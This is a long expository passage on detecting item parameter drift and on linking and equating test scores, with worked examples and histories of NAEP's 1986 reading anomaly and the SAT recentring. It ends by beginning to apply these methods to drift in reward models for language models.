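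When a single item drifts, equally able students do better or worse on that item alone from one year to the next. When students become more able, they do better on every item, by amounts that the Rasch model predicts. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem as drift, but between groups of people instead of between years. For example, an item shows DIF if boys and girls of the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. With only two test dates, we can treat each year's students as a group and use any method for detecting DIF to detect drift.

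### Why items change

Leaks make items easier. Wei He (2022), in *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study*, notes that schools use some computer tests almost daily, so new students may eventually hear about the questions. Suppose 40% of students of a given ability would normally get an item right, and one student in ten has seen the answer. The success rate rises to 46%, and the item appears 0.25 logits easier. (Logits are units of log-odds, which the Rasch model uses to measure both ability and difficulty.) The same leak raises the success rate on a harder item from 20% to 28%, a change of 0.44 logits.

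Teachers can have a similar effect if they drill students on questions they expect to see again. Scores then rise without a matching improvement in the rest of the subject. A new curriculum can also make an item easier, but then students may really have learned the topic. Drift from a changing curriculum tends to be gradual, while a leak can change an item's difficulty suddenly.

Small changes in presentation may also contribute to drift. In Washington State's tenth-grade mathematics test, Liaw found that some reused items had new character names, rearranged graphs or newly bolded keywords. Items that moved forward or back by two places seemed less stable, but the study had too few unstable items to establish the cause.

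Sometimes an item's original difficulty estimate was inaccurate. The South Dakota Department of Education's *South Dakota Science Assessment 2024–2025 Volume 7* describes a retest of items from a bank that several states share. Items that appeared early in the test when first tried out tended to look harder on the retest, when their positions were random (the correlation between original position and change was −0.42). Students may have been fresher when they answered those items in the first tryout.

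### Displacement and the 0.3-logit rule

The simplest check is to subtract an item's recorded difficulty from a new estimate based on recent answers, which gives the item's displacement. Rasch difficulties have no natural zero, so the two sets of estimates first need a common one. Washington's testing office calculated the average difficulty of the reused items, or anchors, in each year and added the difference between the two averages to every new estimate. It then dropped any anchor whose adjusted difficulty differed from the old one by more than 0.30 logits.

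Many testing programmes use the 0.3-logit rule. A change of that size raises the success rate on an item from 50% to 57%. The exact threshold is mostly a convention, and the American Board of Family Medicine and the American Board of Pediatrics both use 0.6 logits. O'Neill and colleagues report that even with this looser threshold, the family medicine board typically flags 10% to 25% of its anchors.

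A fixed threshold also ignores sampling error. Stahl and Muckle (2007), in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, put two standard errors of an item's difficulty at 0.34 logits with 200 examinees and 0.14 with 1,000. With 200 examinees, a stable item can therefore appear to drift by more than 0.3 logits by chance. Sparser data can hide large changes. In one set of records from the tutoring system ASSISTments, the median item had 48 responses spread over ten periods. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) calculates that an item's success rate would have to jump from 50% to 92% between two periods for the change to be detectable.

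Lining up the averages can make stable items appear to drift. Suppose half the anchors become 0.6 logits easier and the other half don't change. The average difficulty falls by 0.3 logits, so after the adjustment the first half look 0.3 logits easier and the stable half look 0.3 logits harder. Stahl and Muckle found this artefact throughout their simulations of drift in one direction. It made stable items look significantly harder only when half the items drifted, and it disappeared when equal numbers drifted each way.

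### Robust z

The robust z statistic reduces the problem by using the median change as its reference, since a few extreme items hardly affect the median. If $D_i$ is the change in item $i$'s difficulty,

$$z_i=\frac{D_i-\text{median}(D)}{0.74\times\text{IQR}(D)}.$$

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the changes. Multiplying it by 0.74 gives the standard deviation if the changes follow a normal distribution. Analysts usually flag an item when its $z$ is above 1.96 or below $-1.96$, which would happen for 5% of normally distributed changes.

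Take ten anchors whose difficulties changed by 0.02, −0.05, 0.08, 0.00, −0.03, 0.05, −0.08, 0.03, −0.60 and −0.01 logits. The median is −0.005. The quartiles are −0.05 and 0.03, so the IQR is 0.08 and the denominator is about 0.059. For the ninth item,

$$z_9=\frac{-0.60+0.005}{0.059}\approx-10.$$

The other nine values lie between −1.3 and 1.4, so only the ninth item is flagged. The average change is −0.059 with all ten items and 0.001 without the ninth. Keeping the ninth item would therefore shift the scale by about 0.06 logits. If the item had leaked, this shift would make the new students seem more able than they are.

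An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, works less well because a drifting item inflates the standard deviation. The table shows what happens if the tenth item, and then the fifth, also becomes 0.60 logits easier.

| Items that became 0.60 easier | Distance from average change | Ordinary z | Robust z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | −0.54 | −2.8 | −10.1 |
| Ninth and tenth | −0.48 | −1.9 | −7.2 |
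| Fifth, ninth and tenth | −0.43 | −1.4 | −1.2 |

With two drifting items, the ordinary z-score misses both. With three, the robust z-score also fails, because the lower quartile now falls on a drifting item and the IQR rises to 0.63. The 0.3-logit rule still catches all three, so it makes sense to look at the size of a change as well as its $z$.

Analysts often remove flagged items one at a time. They take out the worst item, realign the remaining anchors, recalculate the statistics and repeat until no item exceeds the threshold. In the original example, they would stop after one removal because the largest remaining $z$ is about 1.4. Removing items one at a time prevents one bad anchor from distorting the check on the others. But Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that the procedure works only if the remaining items are stable.

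### Comparing students and curves

The Mantel-Haenszel method doesn't require a fitted Rasch model. It sorts students from both years by total score and asks whether students with the same score did equally well on the item. In score group $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of later students who got the item right and wrong, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for earlier students, and $N_k$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

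$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}.$$

Suppose a third of low scorers got the item right in the first year and half did in the second, while the share among high scorers rose from two-thirds to four-fifths. The odds of a correct answer doubled in both groups, from 0.5 to 1 and from 2 to 4, so $\hat\alpha=2$ and the item has become $\log 2\approx0.69$ logits easier. If the later students had only been more able, more of them would have been high scorers, but the success rate within each group would have stayed the same.

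The total score serves as the anchor here, so the comparison is unreliable if many of the items in it have drifted. Even if the items are stable, the total score contains all the information about ability in the answers only if the Rasch model holds. Because the method produces a single odds ratio, it can also miss an item that becomes easier for weak students and harder for strong ones.

The area method can detect such a change. It draws the curve of success against ability for each year and adds up the gaps between them:

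$$A=\sum_\theta |P_1(\theta)-P_2(\theta)|\,\Delta\theta.$$

The area between two Rasch curves equals the change in difficulty. With the two- and three-parameter models, the area also reflects changes in discrimination and guessing. One question in Washington's test, about the probability of a sum on two spinners, changed in difficulty by only about 0.05 logits. But its discrimination rose from 0.47 to 0.70, and it had the largest area of any anchor Liaw studied.

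Some programmes look for early signs of drift while an item is still in normal use by comparing students' answers with the model's predictions. *IRT Residual-Based Approach to Detecting Item Parameter Drift in CAT* (2026) develops such statistics for adaptive tests, which choose each question based on a student's earlier answers. In the science item bank, the size of these prediction errors in 2023 correlated at 0.41 with the change in difficulty found in the 2024 retest. This correlation is strong enough to help choose which items to retest, but too weak to replace the retest.

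### When every anchor drifts together

Suppose all ten items in the earlier example become another 0.5 logits easier, perhaps because the whole test leaked. The ninth item's change is now −1.10, and the others range from −0.42 to −0.58. The median falls to −0.505, but the IQR is still 0.08, so every robust z is unchanged. The ninth item still gets a flag for its extra drift, but the other nine pass even though each is about half a logit easier. If the ninth had drifted like the rest, no item would have been flagged. Washington's rule would also miss the shared shift, because lining up the averages removes the 0.5.

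In the Rasch formula, $\sigma(\theta-b)$, lowering every difficulty $b$ by 0.5 has the same effect as raising every student's ability $\theta$ by 0.5. Either change turns a 50% success rate into 62%, so no analysis of the answers can distinguish a leaked test from better teaching. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) gives the equivalent result for a model in which items also differ in discrimination. With at least three items and unlimited students, this shift is the only thing the data leave undetermined.

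If we knew that one item was stable, we could use it to measure how much students had improved. If it appeared 0.5 logits easier, they must have improved by 0.5 logits. But choosing an item that has drifted can make stable items appear to have drifted instead. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, of which three are stable and two are easier for a second group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If an analyst uses the last item as the anchor, the three stable items appear 0.8 logits harder for that group, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 logits higher. These incorrect estimates fit the answers exactly as well as the true values.

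Real exams can be just as sensitive to the choice of anchor item. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) analyzes a 13-item exam that two groups took in back-to-back sessions. With the first item as the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. Changing the anchor shifted all the differences up or down by the same amount.

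Most methods get around this by assuming that most items are stable. Wallin and Huang show that the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute changes is the median change. In their example the median is zero, so the method finds the right answer. If three of the five items had drifted by the same amount, it would have treated those three as stable and flagged the other two as drifting. A related rule treats the item with the largest difference as the one that changed, but Winsteps' *DIF*, a guide for users of the Rasch analysis program, notes that this isn't always true.

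Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, avoid the assumption by testing only whether the gap in difficulty between two items has changed, which the data can show. In the ten-anchor example, the gap between the eighth and ninth items changed by 0.63 logits, regardless of any change in the students' ability. This is the most defensible approach for detecting relative drift, but it doesn't show which of the two items drifted, and without knowing that we can't measure students' progress.

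Another option is to include new items, which can't have leaked. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) simulated tests in which at least five of the items used to estimate average ability at each sitting were new. This should help against leaks, provided the programme already knows how difficult the new items are. It protects less against a curriculum change, which can affect new and old items alike.

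In *Measuring educational standards* (2004), Goldstein argued that there is no purely objective, statistical way to measure changes in standards. The algebra supports his argument for uniform drift. Evidence that most anchors stayed stable has to come from sources other than the answers, such as records of who had access to the questions or a review of what schools now teach.

### What testing programmes have found

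The largest of these field studies covers MAP Growth, NWEA's adaptive test for American schools. Wei He re-estimated the difficulty of 9,800 items, previously estimated before May 2013, using tests taken between autumn 2017 and spring 2019. New responses averaged about 206,000 per item. The table shows the changes in difficulty, in logits, for the items in the final comparison.

| Subject | Items | Average change | Standard deviation of changes | Largest change | Flagged by robust z |
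|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4,611 | −0.03 | 0.26 | +1.35 | 5.2% |
| Reading | 2,743 | −0.03 | 0.21 | −1.04 | 6.9% |
| Language usage | 1,155 | +0.06 | 0.22 | +1.18 | 6.9% |
| Science | 1,162 | +0.02 | 0.19 | +0.76 | 4.2% |

The percentage of flagged items is a poor measure of how much drift there was. Robust z compares each change with the spread of all the changes, so it flags about 5% of normally distributed changes whether the typical change is tiny or large. The standard deviations are more informative. With 206,000 responses, sampling error for a typical item is less than 0.01 logits, so nearly all of the spread must come from something else. Some of it may come from NWEA's new method of estimating difficulty. In mathematics, just over a fifth of the items moved by more than 0.3 logits.

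These changes largely cancelled out in students' scores. When Wei He rescored samples of tests from 2011 to 2013 with the new difficulties, the average score in each subject and term changed by at most 0.03 logits, less than a third of a point on the reporting scale. But one student's mathematics score fell by 0.50 logits, or five points, because adaptive tests give some students far more drifting items than others.

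The science retest covered 98 items in spring 2024. Half of the scored elements in the elementary school items changed in difficulty by more than 0.12 logits, and half of those in the middle school items by more than 0.09. The median signed change was close to zero in both. The South Dakota Department of Education concludes that the scale as a whole shows no evidence of drift. But the analysis held the other items in the bank at their old difficulties. If the entire bank had become easier, students would have appeared more able and the retested items would have looked stable. The finding therefore rules out a shift limited to the retested items, but not one common to the whole bank.

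In Washington's data, the number of anchors flagged depended heavily on the method. Liaw analysed 60 uses of anchors between consecutive years from 1999 to 2004, with a sample of 6,000 students per year. The state's 0.30 rule would have dropped only one. Robust z flagged nine, with a cutoff of 1.96, and the area method flagged 12, including seven of the nine. Some of the robust z flags look unimportant. Between 2002 and 2003 most anchors hardly moved, so the IQR was only 0.059 logits, and an item that became 0.14 logits easier had a $z$ of 3.4. Some of the area flags may be noise, because Liaw set the threshold from changes in difficulty alone, without allowing for the uncertainty in each item's discrimination.

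Of the nine items that robust z flagged, four had become easier and five harder. Because leaks would have made items easier, they are unlikely to explain most of the drift. But lining up the averages makes the changes balance around zero, which weakens the evidence from the nearly even split.

### Whether to drop drifting items

In the ten-anchor example, keeping the ninth item makes the new students look 0.06 logits more able. The exam board should drop the item if it leaked, because the improvement is then false. But if schools have started teaching its topic well, the improvement is real and dropping the item would hide it. The robust z is −10 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

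Sukin (2010), in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, tested this objection with simulations and with science results from a state where changes in teaching seemed a likely cause of drift. Both analyses supported dropping the flagged items, which placed more students in the right proficiency category and usually did not misrepresent their progress. The recommendation applies to tests with many anchors, where losing a few still leaves the subject well covered.

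Removing drifted questions may do more harm when a test has few anchors. Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve*, simulated a test with only a few questions worth several marks. Dropping those questions can leave anchors that no longer resemble the whole test, but dropping the ones that had drifted generally made score comparisons more accurate. The evidence therefore favours removal by default, though an exam board has good reason to make an exception when it knows a topic has entered the curriculum.

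An exam board can also keep a drifting item in the test but stop using it as an anchor. The board then estimates the item's difficulty from the current data, as it would for a new question. The two medical boards do this with items that exceed their threshold. The South Dakota Department of Education recommends updating the difficulty of every retested item, whether or not it has drifted.

Updating an item's difficulty fits the current data better, but it can obscure what the scale measures. In the HIV example, a new difficulty for 1992 would correctly treat the question as easier, but it wouldn't make the question test specialised immunology again. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the meaning of a score becomes less clear if a board lets too many items change, and they think this trade-off is a large part of why boards use different thresholds.

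## Anchor items, linking and equating

Once an exam board has dealt with the questions that drifted, it can use the remaining anchors to put this year's scores on last year's scale. The scores need this adjustment because the board writes a new version of the exam, called a form, each year, and no two forms are equally hard. A developer who replaces a reward model has a similar problem, since the new model's scores have their own zero point and unit.

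### Separating students from questions

Suppose that last year's students averaged 70% on their test and this year's students averaged 70% on a new one. The two groups may be equally able, or this year's students may be better and their test harder. Now suppose the tests share ten anchor questions, and that students got 60% of these right last year and 66% this year. The log-odds of a correct answer on the anchors rose by about 0.26, so this year's students are roughly 0.26 logits more able. They still averaged 70%, so their test as a whole must be about 0.26 logits harder than last year's. The anchors are no harder than before, so all of the added difficulty must come from the new questions. This year's students would have averaged about 75% on last year's test.

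*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes this common-item design and its alternatives. The design assumes that the anchors relate to the rest of the exam in the same way for both groups. Nobody can check this directly, because no student takes both complete forms. A board can avoid the assumption by giving both forms to the same students, but they may tire or learn from the first. It can also assign the forms at random, as the ACT and (since 2016) the SAT do. That requires reusing an old form, which is risky if its questions have leaked.

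The simplest way to use the anchors is to convert scores in two steps, from the new form to the anchors and then from the anchors to the old form. Suppose this year's students average 30 on the new form, with a standard deviation of 6, and 12 on the anchors, with a standard deviation of 3. A score of 36 on the new form is one standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to 15 on the anchors. Suppose last year's students averaged 11 on the anchors, with a standard deviation of 4, and 32 on the old form, with a standard deviation of 8. For them, 15 on the anchors was also one standard deviation above the mean, so a 36 on the new form converts to a 40 on the old form.

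Another method uses the anchors to estimate how a single combined group would have scored on both forms. The two methods agree if the groups have the same distribution of anchor scores, or if anchor scores correlate perfectly with scores on each form. According to Moses, the combined-group method is more accurate when the groups are similar, while the two-step conversion is less biased when the groups differ a lot.

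### Mean/sigma linking

With the two-parameter model, a board can link the ability scales themselves. Software usually sets the average ability in each group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0 therefore means something different each year, and so does a difference of 1. To convert new abilities to the old scale we need a slope $A$ and an intercept $B$:

$$\theta_{\text{old}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new}}+B.$$

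Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by $A$. The predictions then stay the same, because

$$\frac{a}{A}\big[(A\theta+B)-(Ab+B)\big]=a(\theta-b).$$

The mean/sigma method chooses $A$ and $B$ so that the anchors' difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales. Suppose the anchors have a mean difficulty of −0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.80 on the new scale, but 0.30 and 1.00 on the old one. Then

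$$A=\frac{1.00}{0.80}=1.25,\qquad B=0.30-1.25\times(-0.50)=0.925.$$

A student with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of $1.25\times1.0+0.925=2.175$ on the old one. The new group has a mean of 0.925 and a standard deviation of 1.25 on the old scale, so its students are more able on average than last year's and differ more from one another. The Rasch model fixes the unit, so the slope is always 1 and only the shift needs estimating.

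The method is easy to calculate but sensitive to a few badly estimated anchors. Briggs, in *IRT Equating using mirt*, simulated two 20-question forms with ten anchors and 500 students each. On the old scale, the second group's abilities should have had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The methods gave these estimates:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0.80 |
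| Mean/sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Mean/mean (slope from average discriminations) | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Two easy anchors caused most of the problem with mean/sigma. One had an estimated difficulty of −0.92 in the first group and −3.34 in the second. Leaving out both would have raised the slope, which is also the estimated standard deviation, from 0.51 to 0.68. Briggs warns that a single simulation of this size is noisy, so the table illustrates a weakness of mean/sigma but doesn't reliably rank the other methods.

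### Matching curves and calibrating together

Those two anchors discriminated poorly, so their curves were nearly flat and a large error in difficulty hardly changed the predicted success rates. With the Stocking-Lord slope and intercept, the anchor with the extreme difficulty is still 0.83 logits easier on the new form, but a student with an ability of 0.5 has predicted success rates on it of 77% and 74% under the two sets of estimates. So it makes sense to match predictions instead of difficulties.

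The Stocking-Lord method chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise

$$\sum_k\Big[\sum_j P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta_k)-\sum_j P_j^{\text{new}}(\theta_k)\Big]^2,$$

where $P_j$ is the predicted success rate on anchor $j$, and $\theta_k$ runs over a range of abilities. It therefore compares the total scores that the two sets of estimates predict on the anchors. The Haebara method squares the difference for each anchor before adding them up. Suppose that at some ability the new estimates are 5 percentage points too high for one anchor and 5 too low for another. These errors cancel under Stocking-Lord but add 0.005 to Haebara's criterion. Stocking-Lord suits an exam that reports total scores, while Haebara is the better choice when each question has to match, for example because the board will later reuse them in different combinations.

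Both methods start from separate estimates for each form. Concurrent calibration instead analyses all the answers together, treating the questions a student never saw as missing data and giving each anchor a single difficulty. This uses the data most efficiently if the model fits and the anchors are stable, so it works well for building a new scale. It is less convenient for an exam that has already reported scores, because adding new answers changes the old estimates. It can also hide drift, because if an anchor has become easier, its single estimate will fall between its difficulties in the two years.

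Fixed-parameter calibration holds the anchors at their old values and estimates everything else from the new answers. This puts new questions directly on the existing scale, which suits a large question bank. The analyst must let the new group's mean and standard deviation vary, or the software will apply last year's mean and standard deviation to this year's students. The method also carries any error in the old values over to the new questions. Analysing the forms separately at least once lets a board compare the two sets of estimates and look for drifting anchors before it fixes or combines them.

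The choice of separate method often matters less than the quality of the data. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026) compared five of these methods, including mean/sigma, Haebara and Stocking-Lord, in simulations with 25 to 1,000 students. The method had only a minor effect on how closely the estimates matched the true values. Anchors that discriminated well improved the match a lot, which is consistent with Briggs's example, where poorly discriminating anchors caused the problem.

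### When are two scores interchangeable?

Software can calculate a slope and an intercept for any two sets of numbers, even if the resulting scores don't mean the same thing. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) discusses five requirements for equating, the strictest kind of linking. The table applies these requirements to a form that is harder than the original, one that is less reliable, and one that measures something else.

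| Requirement | Harder form | Less reliable form | Different skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forms measure the same thing | Met | Met | Not met |
| Both are equally reliable | Met if not too hard | Not met | Possibly met |
| Converting a score and converting it back returns the original | Met | Met | Met |
| Students have no reason to prefer either form | Nearly met | Not met | Not met |
| The conversion is the same for every group of students | Nearly met | Doubtful | Not met |

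Equating can correct for a test form that is moderately harder than another. But if the form is so hard that weaker students mostly guess, their scores become less reliable, and no conversion can recover the lost information.

A less reliable test form gives weak students a better chance of passing. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and a student would average 60 over many attempts on either of two forms. If the random error has a standard deviation of 3 points on one form and 6 on the other, the student passes 5% of the time on the first and 20% on the second. A student who would average 70 passes 95% and 80% of the time. Weak students should therefore choose the less reliable form and strong students the more reliable one, even though both forms give the right score on average. Students can be indifferent between two forms only if the forms are equally reliable, although the Rasch commentary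 *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement.

When two tests measure different skills, the conversion between their scores depends on whose results are used. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) gives the average scores and standard deviations for more than a million students who graduated in 1990. If we match mathematics scores to verbal scores using only the women's results, a mathematics score of 500 becomes a verbal score of about 461. Using only the men's results, it becomes 430. Neither conversion is wrong for its own group, but they don't make mathematics and verbal scores interchangeable.

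Symmetry, the third requirement in the table, rules out ordinary regression. If two tests correlate at 0.8, a student who scores 2 standard deviations above the mean on one should, on average, score 1.6 above the mean on the other. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28 instead of 2. Regression is still useful when an admissions office wants to predict how a student would do on another test.

A concordance is a table that matches scores on two similar tests, such as the ACT and the SAT. Mathematics made up a quarter of the summed ACT score but half of the SAT's combined verbal and mathematics score, so the concordance differed for men and women. Moses recounts Dorans's advice to publish such tables only for tests that correlate at 0.866 or more, because at that correlation knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. When the correlation is weaker, predicting one score from the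 other is more accurate than using a concordance.

### Choosing the anchors

Moses repeats the usual advice that a test should have at least 20 anchors or that anchors should make up at least 20% of it. Experiments suggest that fewer can be enough. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* reviews earlier studies in which 10 to 30 anchors worked well and five did not. In its own simulations, adding anchors helped most when there were few of them, and a longer test partly made up for a smaller share of anchors. Li found that the number of anchors affected the link much more than the ability of the two groups did.

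In Wei He's MAP Growth study, ordinary drift in the difficulty of mathematics questions had a standard deviation of 0.26 logits. If anchors drift independently by that much, the average of five of them has an error of $0.26/\sqrt5\approx0.12$ logits, and the average of 20 has an error of 0.06. Testing more students doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of questions. Boards usually leave it out of their standard errors, since they treat the questions as fixed and allow only for the sampling of students.

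The anchors should also resemble the whole test in content. Suppose an exam is half algebra and half geometry, and this year's students are 0.6 logits better at algebra but no better at geometry, which makes them 0.3 logits better overall. If all the anchors are algebra questions, the board will conclude that the students are 0.6 logits better overall, overestimate the difficulty of the new form and award everyone too many points.

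Anchors that match the test's full range of difficulty matter less than people long assumed. Moses recommends anchors with about the same average difficulty as the test, but notes that they don't need the same spread. Mean/sigma linking still needs some spread because it estimates the slope from two standard deviations. If all the anchors were equally difficult, both would be close to zero and the slope would be mostly noise.

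Anchors also have to work the same way in both years. When they count towards the score, they should appear in similar positions on both forms. When they form a separate section that doesn't count, students must not be able to recognise it, because they would probably not try as hard if they did.

### How errors accumulate

Exam boards usually link each new form to a recent one, which was itself linked to an earlier one. Suppose each link shifts the scale by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 logits. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so after four links the standard deviation is

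$$\sqrt{4\times0.05^2}=0.10.$$

If each link adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.20 after 16 links. If the errors all go in the same direction, for example because anchors keep leaking, errors of 0.05 add up to 0.20 after only four links. Errors in the slope multiply, so four slopes that are each 2% too large stretch the scale by about 8%.

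Frequent testing makes the problem worse. Suppose a board doubles the number of forms it gives each year for the same number of students. Each link then has half as many students, which raises its sampling error by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Having twice as many links raises the accumulated error by another factor of $\sqrt2$, so the accumulated error doubles.

A board can slow this growth by linking each form to several old ones. Between 1994 and 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four. If their errors were independent, averaging four links with an error of 0.05 each would give an error of 0.025. The real benefit is smaller because the old forms share some of their history. The board can also spot a problem when one link differs from the other three. The most direct check is to give a very old form again and compare the new link with the one the chain implies. Moses describes a study that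 did this for the SAT. This check requires the old questions to have stayed secret, whereas a chain with different anchors at each link exposes each question for a shorter time.

### Scales that span school grades

Some tests place pupils of different ages on one vertical scale to measure their growth. A third-grade test would be far too easy for eighth-graders, so exam boards link the tests for neighbouring grades. Connecting the third-grade test to the eighth-grade one takes five links, and the skill that the tests measure changes along the way.

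Moses gives the example of dividing whole numbers. If schools teach it in third and fourth grade, pupils will improve at it much more in those years than in fifth and sixth grade. The growth a scale shows therefore depends on which topics the anchors cover. Suppose that between fifth and sixth grade pupils improve by 0.2 logits in arithmetic and 0.8 in fractions. Growth is then 0.50 logits on anchors split evenly between the two topics but only 0.32 on anchors that are four-fifths arithmetic, and each figure is correct for its own set of anchors.

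A board can instead give pupils in every grade one additional test that covers the whole subject. This defines growth consistently, but younger pupils must attempt topics they haven't been taught. The choice of statistical model also matters. In several vertical scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank in higher grades, so weaker pupils appeared to be catching up. Researchers never established the cause, though they suspected early estimation methods and changes in the skills tested. Newer vertical scales generally don't show this shrinkage, but their scores still aren't interchangeable across grades.

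### The reading scores of 1986

Even anchors with unchanged wording can fail if the test around them changes. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track achievement over time. Its 1986 reading scores fell steeply from 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that this was apparently the first such abnormal result in NAEP's 18-year history, and that it delayed publication by at least four months.

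Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the many small changes to the assessment as a possible explanation, but the researchers could not estimate their effect from the existing data. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that most members of an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, which they thought might have hurt poorer students' performance and so lowered the averages. But Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, argued that the decline was real.

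To settle the matter, NAEP planned to give both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test in 1988. When similar groups of pupils take two versions in the same year, any difference in their results must come from the versions. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presents the analysis. According to Education Week (1990), it found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent collapse probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes the apparent collapse partly to changes in the order and context of the questions.

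The explanation is convincing but incomplete. The 1990 analysis described the results as not fully understood, and NAEP again decided not to publish the 1986 scores. Such a problem would be hard to detect from the 1986 answers alone, because a context that makes every anchor harder lowers scores just as a fall in ability would. Moses lists equal testing conditions as a requirement for equating, in addition to the five in the table above. The 1990 analysis gave similar advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

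### Recentring the SAT

The SAT had the opposite problem, because its scale stayed linked to the past for so long that the scores became misleading. Until 1940, the test's administrators set the average score for each group of candidates at 500, whatever the group's ability. This was unfair to anyone who took the test alongside stronger candidates, and it made scores from different years impossible to compare. From 1941 on, they linked new verbal tests to the April 1941 scale, on which 10,654 students had averaged about 500. They gave mathematics a lasting scale in 1942.

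These links showed a decline that annual rescaling would have hidden. From about 1963 to 1980, the verbal average fell from about 475 to 425 and the mathematics average from about 500 to 470. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because a 1975 study, cited by Moses, found evidence that both scales had drifted between 1963 and 1973.

By 1990 the average SAT scores were 422 for verbal and 475 for mathematics, but many people wrongly believed that both were 500. A student with 450 in each was above average in verbal and below average in mathematics. The verbal scale also no longer worked properly at the top. A perfect paper often converted to only 760 to 780, but the College Board, which owns the test, reported it as 800, so leaving out one of the 85 questions could lower a student's score by 30 to 40 points.

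In April 1995 the College Board replaced the 1941 group with the 1,052,000 students who graduated in 1990. Its statisticians combined results from 35 editions of the test and converted each student's rank to a bell-shaped scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 110. They chose 110 instead of the traditional 100 so that the best papers would reach 800 without adjustment. The table shows some of the equivalent scores that Dorans reports.

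| Share of the 1990 group with this score or higher | Verbal, old | Verbal, new | Mathematics, old | Mathematics, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 | 760 | 750 | 750 |
| 10% | 570 | 640 | 650 | 640 |
| 25% | 500 | 570 | 560 | 570 |
| 50% | 420 | 500 | 470 | 500 |
| 75% | 340 | 420 | 380 | 430 |
| 90% | 280 | 360 | 310 | 360 |

The conversion kept students in the same order within each subject, apart from ties created or broken by rounding, but it changed comparisons between subjects. On the old scale, women had averaged 417 in verbal and 454 in mathematics, so they appeared better at mathematics. On the new scale, they averaged 495 in verbal and 482 in mathematics. Dorans argues that neither scale represents the truth. Anchors had kept each subject's scale comparable over time, but they didn't establish whether a verbal 500 and a mathematics 500 represented equal ability, a comparison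 that has always depended on the choice of reference group.

Recentred scores could be confused with old ones because both ranged from 200 to 800, so the College Board marked the new scores with an R until 2001 and published conversion tables. Critics accused recentring of making the test easier, although the questions were as difficult as before. Diegmueller (1994) opened her news story on the plan by saying that scores would "rise automatically". Researchers could still follow trends across the change because the College Board (2001) restated earlier averages on the new scale. On that scale, the verbal average was 502 in 1981, 500 in 1990 and 506 in 2001.

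## Which testing methods carry over to reward signals

To use these methods on a reward model, a developer must first decide what corresponds to the student, the question and the examiner. There are two sensible ways to do this, and they can represent different kinds of drift.

### Two mappings

One mapping treats the policy as the examinee, each prompt as an item and the reward model as the rater. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the many-facet Rasch model then says

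$$\text{log-odds of acceptance}=\theta_{\text{policy}}-\delta_{\text{prompt}}-\rho_{\text{rater}}.$$

*DualEval* (2026) gives each language model an ability rating and each prompt ratings for difficulty and discrimination, and uses a reward model to score open-ended answers. If two models' answers to a prompt both score badly, *DualEval* counts both as failures and ignores which was slightly better.

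This mapping can express a better policy, a leaked prompt or a stricter rater, but it has no term for a reward model that misjudges one policy's answers. Suppose the reward model is accurate on the old policy's answers but overrates the new policy's by 0.5 logits. The formula still fits the scores perfectly if the new policy's ability is set 0.5 logits too high, just as a uniform drift in exam questions can look like an improvement in the students.

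The other mapping treats the reward model as the examinee and each labelled pair as an item. The reward model gets an item right if it gives a higher score to the answer that judges preferred. If judges later reverse their verdict on a pair, the answer key changes, and every reward model that got the item right now gets it wrong. A stale reward model does worse on recent pairs than its results on older ones would predict, while a retrained model does not. This pattern is differential item functioning. Meta's table of four reward models tested on four batches of labels has this form.

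| What happens | Policy as examinee | Reward model as examinee |
|---|---|---|
| The policy improves | Its ability rises | Its answers form new items |
| Anchors leak into training | Leaked prompts become easier | Leaked pairs become easier |
| The judge's standard changes | Severity changes, if the judge is the rater | The answer key changes |
| A fixed reward model goes stale | Looks like a change in the policy's ability | The model fails on new pairs that a retrained model gets right |

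### The argument for transfer

The case for borrowing from educational testing has four premises:

1. Rewards and test scores are both measurements on a logistic scale.
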